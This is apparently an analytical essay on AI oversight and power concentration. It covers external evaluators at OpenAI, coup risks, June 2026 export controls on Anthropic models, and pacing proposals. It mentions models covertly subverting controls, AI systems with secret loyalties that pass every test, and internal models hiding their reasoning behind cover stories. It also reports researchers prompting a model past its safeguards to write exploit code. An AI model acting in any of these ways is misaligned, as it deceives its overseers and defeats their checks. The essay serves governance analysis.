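Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

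Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, from Apollo's two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

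Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the organisations could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance approached Apollo's team, the team had to involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule could weaken oversight more than any limit on computing power, since employees may not raise a worry if their employer will hear of the conversation.

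OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had written that OpenAI interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), OpenAI said the pilot included models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo might be unable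 to reach a definitive finding, and Transluce reported that its own access was not comparable to an employee's either.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, and the two sides may partly be describing different stages. But if Meinke is right, Apollo could not answer most of its questions, because the training of one model reveals little about what models do in internal use. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to arise in any of five stages of development, and each reviewer has the earlier 20% chance of catching a flaw in a stage they see. Ten independent reviewers would catch it 89% of the time if they saw all five stages, but only 18% of the time if they all saw the same single stage.

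OpenAI had at least agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and readers learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Without that right, a report based on a narrow assessment might have looked like a finding that nothing was wrong.

METR's role seems broader in some ways. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

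OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

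The accord extends outside review to companies that had made no promise like Altman's, but it is not binding and has no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies also hire their own auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that Bodkin and colleagues want to avoid. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it before the auditor has examined any models.

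## What happens to power when few people take part

Outside reviewers can examine a developer's systems only if the developer lets them in or a government forces it to. Both would become less likely if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals and of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Limits on participation could widen that lead, because they slow everyone who might catch up.

### How a lead grows

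A three-month lead is a modest advantage while AI improves at a steady pace, but self-improvement could make it a much larger one. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Suppose the leader's next doubling takes five months and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader's software is about 1.4 times as good as the rival's at the start and about 6 times as good after a year and a half. If every doubling took five months, the ratio would stay at about 1.5.

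The rival in this example has as much computing power as the leader but learns nothing from the leader. If the rival could copy some of the leader's methods or use its models for research, the gap would grow more slowly. Exclusion hinders this kind of spread, which Chan and colleagues say could help preserve checks on power.

Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. They also worry that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate important decision-makers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme possibility, that the first project to build AI of human-level generality could become a de facto world government. It also lists "not much" among the possible outcomes, since competitors might soon catch up.

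Publishing the methods wouldn't be enough to let outsiders repeat the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies acknowledge running tens of thousands of AI agents internally at any given time, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. To check a result from such a workforce, a university group would need comparable agents and the chips to run them, or it would have to take the developer's word for the result.

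### Fewer people who could object

A company that fully automated its research would need very few researchers. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that losing these people could matter more than any speedup in research, because employees know what their company is doing and can object or go to a journalist.

People could be shut out of AI development without anyone planning it. They cost more than AI and may slow it down, so a company that kept them could lose to one that didn't. Staff who stayed might also learn less and less about the work. If the company automated its record-keeping and incident reports too, its board and regulators would know less about the work.

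An abuse may be much less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 98% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 10 do.

The danger argument uses the same formula to show that many developers are riskier than few. Within each developer, however, it favours having many people, at least when the danger is abuse by the leadership. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* takes a similar position, calling for a workforce large enough for trustworthy internal deliberation and at least a few developers to keep one another in check, without letting the ability to build advanced AI spread freely.

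The 98% figure is too optimistic for a real company, because colleagues share loyalties and often own shares in their employer, and a leader can hide a project from most of the staff. Each insider might also leak a dangerous method. However, automation could make each employee more productive and therefore more worth hiring, at least for a while. AI systems could also do some of the auditing and whistleblowing, but someone would have to assign them that job, and a leader planning an abuse would have good reason not to.

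### Power without accomplices

The most detailed account of how limiting participation could end badly is *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The report starts from the premise that a coup has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to cooperate, and that enough refusals will stop it. If AI could do those people's jobs, coup leaders would no longer need to persuade them.

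Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. In one, a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to one person. This depends on what governments buy and what rules they attach to those purchases, and has little to do with who takes part in AI research.

The leader of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which pass every test and later act for the leader. A military robot, for example, might behave perfectly until the leader attempts a coup. This risk depends heavily on how many people take part in development. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* estimates that dozens or perhaps hundreds of people now have some oversight of each major release, and that several see even a small change. If AI did the training and one person gave the instructions, nobody else might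 notice that a secret loyalty had been added.

Finally, a few people could become strong enough to take over by keeping the best systems to themselves and using them for strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion. Exclusion leads most directly to this danger, which requires only that no one else has comparable systems, even if the AI has no hidden flaw.

Self-improvement makes the last two routes more plausible, because it replaces the researchers who would notice a model's secret loyalty and widens the gap between the best system and the next best. All of this assumes AI much more capable than today's. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their best systems with several other parties and audit models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from independent suppliers.

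Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, she points out that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and asks what happens if people with vast AI workforces can bypass them.

### Unfairness, decisions and abuse

Critics of exclusion may argue that it is unfair to scientists, that it lets a few people decide for everyone, or that it makes abuse easier. Each claim needs different evidence, and some would be weaker than others if human researchers stopped affecting research output.

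The objection that exclusion is unfair to scientists weakens the most if people no longer add anything to AI research, because a scientist kept out of it then loses no chance to contribute. Some unfairness remains, because the best models are also tools for medicine and physics, and a scientist without them can't compete with one who has them. But if the danger is great enough, fairness to scientists is a weak objection. For example, only two laboratories in the world may keep live smallpox virus, and that is hardly unfair to other virologists.

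The objection that a few people should not decide for everyone does not depend on how much research anyone produces, so recursive self-improvement does not weaken it. But readmitting researchers would do little to address it, because billions of people would still have no say even if a thousand scientists joined those who now decide whether to train the next model.

The claim about abuse still holds in part, because employees can resist an employer who misuses AI by refusing to work or by telling someone. Refusing to work is a threat only while the company needs the work, so full automation would end that power even if the company excluded nobody. To tell someone, employees only need to know what is going on and understand it. Excluding researchers would therefore remove witnesses who could make the company safer even if it had no use for their ideas, just as outsiders who add nothing to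 the research can still find errors in it.

### The case for fewer projects

Wide access can also help people who want to do harm. Chan and colleagues give an example of why defenders might not keep up. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. In a field like this, giving attackers and defenders the same AI would favour the attackers.

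Rivalry between projects is another problem. *AI centralization and the one ring* is deliberately one-sided in warning against letting a single project win, but it still acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. A government might find one project easier to guard and regulate than five.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines in detail whether to merge the Western projects into one or keep several, and gives arguments on both sides of each issue. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

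| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | No race between Western companies; pooled computing power might lengthen the lead over China | China might merge its projects and speed up too; regulation could restrain several companies, and competition can reward safety |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect, with more money and government help | A bigger prize might attract earlier and more serious attacks; governments could help several companies protect themselves |
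| Power | A well-designed project could have built-in checks and let other companies sell access to its models | Rivals can expose wrongdoing and have a reason to sell good AI to everyone else |

A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Forethought says this could shrink the American lead, though anyone who wants more time for safety work could see the slower pace as a benefit. A government that had merged the companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

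Forethought thinks the overall effect of merging AI projects into one is very unclear. Its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power and the benefits probably wouldn't make up for that. Competitors restrain a company even if it breaks its promises to respect checks and balances. Forethought asks what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power".

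That conclusion depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. The writers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. They say many others put it higher, and they list their estimate among the ways they could be wrong. Someone who put the risk at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it would make that catastrophe much less likely. The note is also rough and dates from December 2024, before METR measured how much faster Anthropic was progressing.

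Forethought argues that rising training costs don't make a single project inevitable, as some people believe, because there is room for a second developer if AI revenue is more than double the cost of training. A leader could still pull far ahead of its rivals through self-improvement, but a government could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

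As in the race models, the number of projects is separate from the number of researchers. A single project could employ thousands of scientists, while five companies could each shut nearly everyone out. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government excluded a very large number of people from two frontier models, for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere.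 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the directive barred some Anthropic employees from using models their own company had made. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, Americans included.

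Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government also told Anthropic it knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

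At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the order was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department. The two sides disagreed about how serious the safeguard failure was, and outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

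The order ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick sent a letter allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So for a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public couldn't use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

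On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and staff to help test them. Users began regaining access to both models on July 1.

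Nationality was a crude test of danger compared with Anthropic's limits on AI development work, which depend on what a user asks for. The order covered a customer's employees in Canada and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but not an American with bad intentions.

In this episode, a government stopped a leading developer within hours, so at least one check on private power still worked. But the government itself faced few checks. Lutnick acted through a private letter, and Kessler said that no review by other departments was required. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating an AI model itself as a controlled export, and noted that Commerce had long held that using software remotely is not an export.

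In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and the criteria he would use to restore access. A customer also sued, but the restriction ended through negotiation with Anthropic. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the administration's voluntary process. A company that expects such a restriction may not feel that the process is voluntary. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

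### Dependence on a few suppliers

Andrew Ng, an AI scientist who once led the Google Brain research team, saw Anthropic's limits and the government's order as two examples of the same power. He concluded that businesses and countries would now look for AI that nobody else could take away, especially open-source models. He thought the export controls were inappropriate and found Anthropic's safety argument for restricting AI research hollow, since the whole field, including Anthropic, had built on openly published work.

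Ng compares AI with computer chips. China's chip industry made slow progress for decades, then sped up once the United States began limiting its access. He expects restrictions on AI to have a similar effect, though he admits that frontier models are hard to train and that many efforts to do so may not succeed.

If he is right, exclusion could increase the number of developers, which it was supposed to limit. In the earlier illustration, each developer has a 2% chance per year of starting an unsafe run. If a country that had lost access responded by building a sixth frontier developer, the yearly risk of at least one unsafe run would rise from 9.6% to 11.4%. The new developer would also give customers an alternative if a company or a government cut them off again.

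## Arrangements between open access and exclusion

A country or company that loses access to the best models has a reason to build its own, so it matters how many people a restriction shuts out and for how long. Several people have proposed arrangements between open access and exclusion. The proposals differ on who does the research, who may use the strongest models, who checks those models and who decides whether to continue. Their assumptions about self-improvement also differ.

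### Taking the best model away from its maker

Jeremy Howard of Fast AI made the simplest proposal in June 2026, during the dispute over the limits on Claude Fable 5. In a Twitter thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, Howard suggested that whichever laboratory has the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else use it. He reasoned that the frontier then "by definition" couldn't advance, and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of choosing the opposite.

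Howard would rather see self-improvement opened up and democratized "as much as possible" than slowed down. He offered the rule to test whether any developer that has the best model and calls for a slowdown is being consistent.

The frontier would stop advancing only until a rival overtook the leader. If a rival is three months behind, the leader makes no progress, and using the leader's model doubles the rival's pace, the rival would draw level after six weeks, and its next improvement would advance the frontier. The ban would then pass to the rival, and the former leader would be allowed to use the rival's model to catch up. The two developers could keep overtaking each other indefinitely. The rule would delay progress at the frontier by about six weeks at the start and perhaps a little more at each change of leader.

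*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A three-month lead is therefore a plausible example. The leader might also keep making progress, since it could continue its research with its staff and its second-best model.

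The rule would stop frontier AI from advancing only if it barred everyone from using the top model to build a better one. That would no longer be Howard's proposal, because outsiders would lose the access he wants them to have.

His other claim, about power, is stronger. If everyone except the leader can use the leader's model for research, the leader's advantage shrinks. Second place would become the best position, which might make developers less eager to pull ahead. But a developer could avoid the rule by keeping its best model secret, so that nobody could rank it. Anyone who accepts the danger argument will also object that the rule gives the best research tool to every careless rival with a large computing cluster.

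The leader would also have to agree to all this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI developers that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Howard's rule would require the leader to slow down and also help its rivals speed up.

### Checking the researcher

Anthropic filters requests for frontier development work by their content, regardless of who sent them. Lambert would rather the company check who is asking. He thinks academics and non-profit researchers should get the models without these safeguards, and that the only valid argument against this is a developer's wish to control frontier AI. He treats that as a "know your customer" problem, like a bank's duty to verify its account holders' identities.

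A developer worried about careless rivals would need more than an applicant's name and university address. It would also want to know whom the applicant works for, how much computing power the group has and who else will use the account. A small academic laboratory could answer these questions fairly easily, and its answers would usually show that it lacks the means to train a frontier model.

Some researchers would need clearance in more than one field. One reader of Lambert's post, who builds language models of genomes, had given up trying to talk to Fable. Building such models could trigger both the biology and AI filters, so a programme for biologists alone might not help.

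Publication is harder to control, because identity checks can stop a rival from posing as a university but not from reading a paper. If a vetted scientist used a top model to find a much better training method and published it, every developer could use it. The programme could require scientists to delay such papers, but this would weaken Lambert's main reason for wanting access, which is that science depends on independent researchers evaluating one another's ideas.

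The problem is much smaller for research that tests what a model can do. For example, the shadow evaluations of AI agents, which had to leave out Fable 5, measured how well agents do research without showing anyone how to train a better agent. A vetting programme could begin with such studies and consider research on training methods case by case.

The developer would still decide who gets access. A group that had just published an embarrassing result about a model might have to apply to that model's maker for access to the next one. An independent body could do the vetting instead, but Lambert proposes that Anthropic run the programme. An alternative to such a programme is to build open models, which people can use without permission. Lambert worked on one, Olmo, and calls it a "wonderful success", but says that building research infrastructure isn't the same as having to fight for access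 to the tools.

### A delay before each model helps to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He set out possible legislation in a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejected a general pause there as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first and believes that it can be built safely.

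His plan has five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could verify that safety controls work as described. The plan would also limit the speed of self-improvement and include some means of controlling the pace of frontier development as a whole.

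Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI-written code for filtering data, which is mundane, to models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks the extreme form may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it. The speed limit would require a developer that trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could use the new model for other things, such as safety research.

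A simple calculation shows why a fixed delay acts as a speed limit. Suppose that AI improves in proportion to the quality $A$ of the models that do the research. Without a wait, quality grows at a rate $g$ per year. With a wait of $W$ years, today's research relies on the models of $W$ years ago:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=g\,A(t-W)$$

If quality then grows steadily at a rate $r$, that rate must satisfy

$$r=g\,e^{-rW}$$

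If $g=1$ at the present pace, quality multiplies by about 2.7 each year. The table compares this with a pace ten times as fast.

| Growth rate without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

A 75-day wait cuts the growth rate by 16% at the present pace and by 58% at the faster one. It therefore slows progress most during an intelligence explosion, when time for safety work is most scarce. The calculation assumes that all progress depends on the models. People can contribute their own ideas without waiting, so the effect would be smaller while they still do much of the research.

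The AI Futures Project used a far more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The longer second delay is consistent with the wait mattering more once research has accelerated. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that a rule covering every incremental improvement is in force from January 2027.

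Developers might avoid Amodei's waiting period by improving their models in small steps. The wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone has to define "significantly". If the threshold were a 20% improvement, a developer could make five successive improvements of 10% each and end up with a model 61% better without ever having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period.

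#### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. This is close to what Howard asked of the company in June, but it lasts only two weeks and doesn't give outsiders the access that Anthropic denies itself. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

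A 90-day wait suits outside review much better than a 14-day wait. A review as long as METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic could finish within 90 days but would be less than a fifth done after 14. Evaluators already inside a company should be quicker because they know its systems. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

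Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and models can keep finding better methods during those six weeks and use them when training starts.

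The two judgements don't really conflict, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. It would be fairer to judge this delay by whether the weights are more secure in January, since that was its main purpose.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. These measures are voluntary, so the company can drop them.

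### Who should be able to say no

Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes how the Commerce Department cut off two of his company's models in June. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving the decision to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

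A government could apply the brake by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or by stopping them from training or deploying more capable models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland and his colleagues prefer limits on computing power, because they think the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough. They would still give the government the power to block training or deployment, since they think that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

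David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objected to this kind of approach before the November plan appeared. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he argued product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

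Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that critics have also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules written in its own favour. In August he said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most advanced models.

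That charge is more plausible for the November plan's compulsory testing and power to block than for its waiting period. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest new model and give its rivals time to catch up, so a market leader would have little selfish reason to want one. Under the testing and blocking rules, however, a challenger about to reach the frontier would have to satisfy an agency that had learned its job by examining the incumbents, perhaps using standards they had helped write. An exemption for small companies wouldn't help a challenger that had outgrown it.

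Liability can't easily replace advance checks when the harm may be irreversible. A court can order compensation after a product has injured someone, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs far more than it owns. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by complying with the new rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on this, but considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He doubts that a company does much good by racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example of caution.

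Some people who don't oppose regulation also object to Amodei's influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The November plan partly addresses this by giving legal power to a government agency. But none of its five principles lets scientists outside the companies use the strongest models, and the public would have a say only through its elected representatives.

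### Preparing to slow down

An agency in one country can't restrain developers in another. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

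The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then exceed people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked only for the mechanisms for a slowdown to be ready, not for an immediate slowdown.

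That made the letter easy to sign, even for someone who thinks the current pace is fine. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes self-improvement as a giant collective action problem. Each company might accept a slower pace if its rivals did too, but none can arrange that alone. The letter does not specify who would operate the tools, what would trigger a slowdown or who would check compliance. These are most of the difficult questions, but postponing them may have been sensible because the aim was to get competitors to sign the same letter.

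Lifland and his colleagues prefer a different order, in which AI research and development pauses as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China, and negotiations for an international agreement follow. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to manage this alone. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. The letter's proposal needs far less political agreement, but its tools might not be ready in time if the early forecasts of full automation are right.

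### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a more restrictive arrangement, in which the companies would stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

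The public wouldn't necessarily lose all the benefits, because companies could still offer outsiders the results through products for business, science and mathematics. A chemist, for instance, might get a tool that designs molecules but not be able to query the model behind it.

This would reverse Howard's rule by giving the developer sole use of its best model for frontier research. It would do much to prevent misuse by customers, because only the developer's staff could use the model. But a self-improving loop would start inside a developer, so keeping the model there would do nothing to prevent one.

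Unreleased models have already done harm outside the companies that built them. Mills cites the attack on Hugging Face as one example. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Internal use would also leave nearly all the checking to staff and to evaluators whom the company admits. Mills's sources report that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it, which makes checking harder, and fewer people would be able to do it. Companies that chose internal use would have to give evaluators more access than they do now to make up for the lost scrutiny, but the proposal does not require them to.

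### Bringing in more scientists near the threshold

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, imagined in a 2022 interview for the company's podcast that as developers approached very powerful AI, they might stop trying to improve its performance and study it in minute detail instead. The world's best scientists and mathematicians would work on the problem together, and might even prove what the system could and couldn't do.

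If the irrelevance argument is right, people matter less as AI gets closer to building itself. Hassabis's idea implies that outside scientists would matter most at that point, because they would be trying to understand the system rather than improve it.

His choice of mathematicians looks different now that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI could presumably do much of the proving. The idea could still work, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But a correct proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, so someone must first define precisely what it would mean for a model to be safe. Many of the best minds might spend the whole gathering on that definition.

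The plan also depends on recognising the threshold and getting rivals to stop at it. If self-improvement is a spectrum, as Amodei argues, there may be no obvious moment to call scientists in. A waiting period after each major model would at least give them regular dates to start work. But ninety days is a short time for people who have never seen the system, so they would need access to earlier models well in advance.

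### The proposals side by side

The entries on assumptions are partly inferences from what each proposal would need in order to work.

| Proposal | Who does the research | Who may use the strongest models | Who checks | Who decides | What it assumes about self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gives up its best model for frontier research | Everyone, but the leader works without its top model | Everyone else | Nobody specified | The leader, by agreeing to the rule | The best model is the main source of further progress |
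| Vetted access | Developers and approved outside scientists | Both groups | The developer vets people; scientists test models | The developer | Most scientists couldn't start a dangerous run |
| Waiting period with embedded evaluators | Developers, using older models during the wait | Developers, but not for capabilities research until the wait ends | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | A government agency, within a legal process | Full self-improvement may come soon, and extra time makes it safer |
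| *Pacing the Frontier* | No change for now | No change for now | Left open | Governments, with international agreement | Progress may soon outrun understanding and control |
| Internal use only | Developers' staff and AI | Developers only; others get products | Staff and anyone the company admits | The developer | Release is a greater danger than internal use |
| Scientists gathered near the threshold | Work on performance stops; outside scientists join to study the system | Developers and the invited scientists | The invited scientists | Left open | People can recognise the threshold and still understand the system there |
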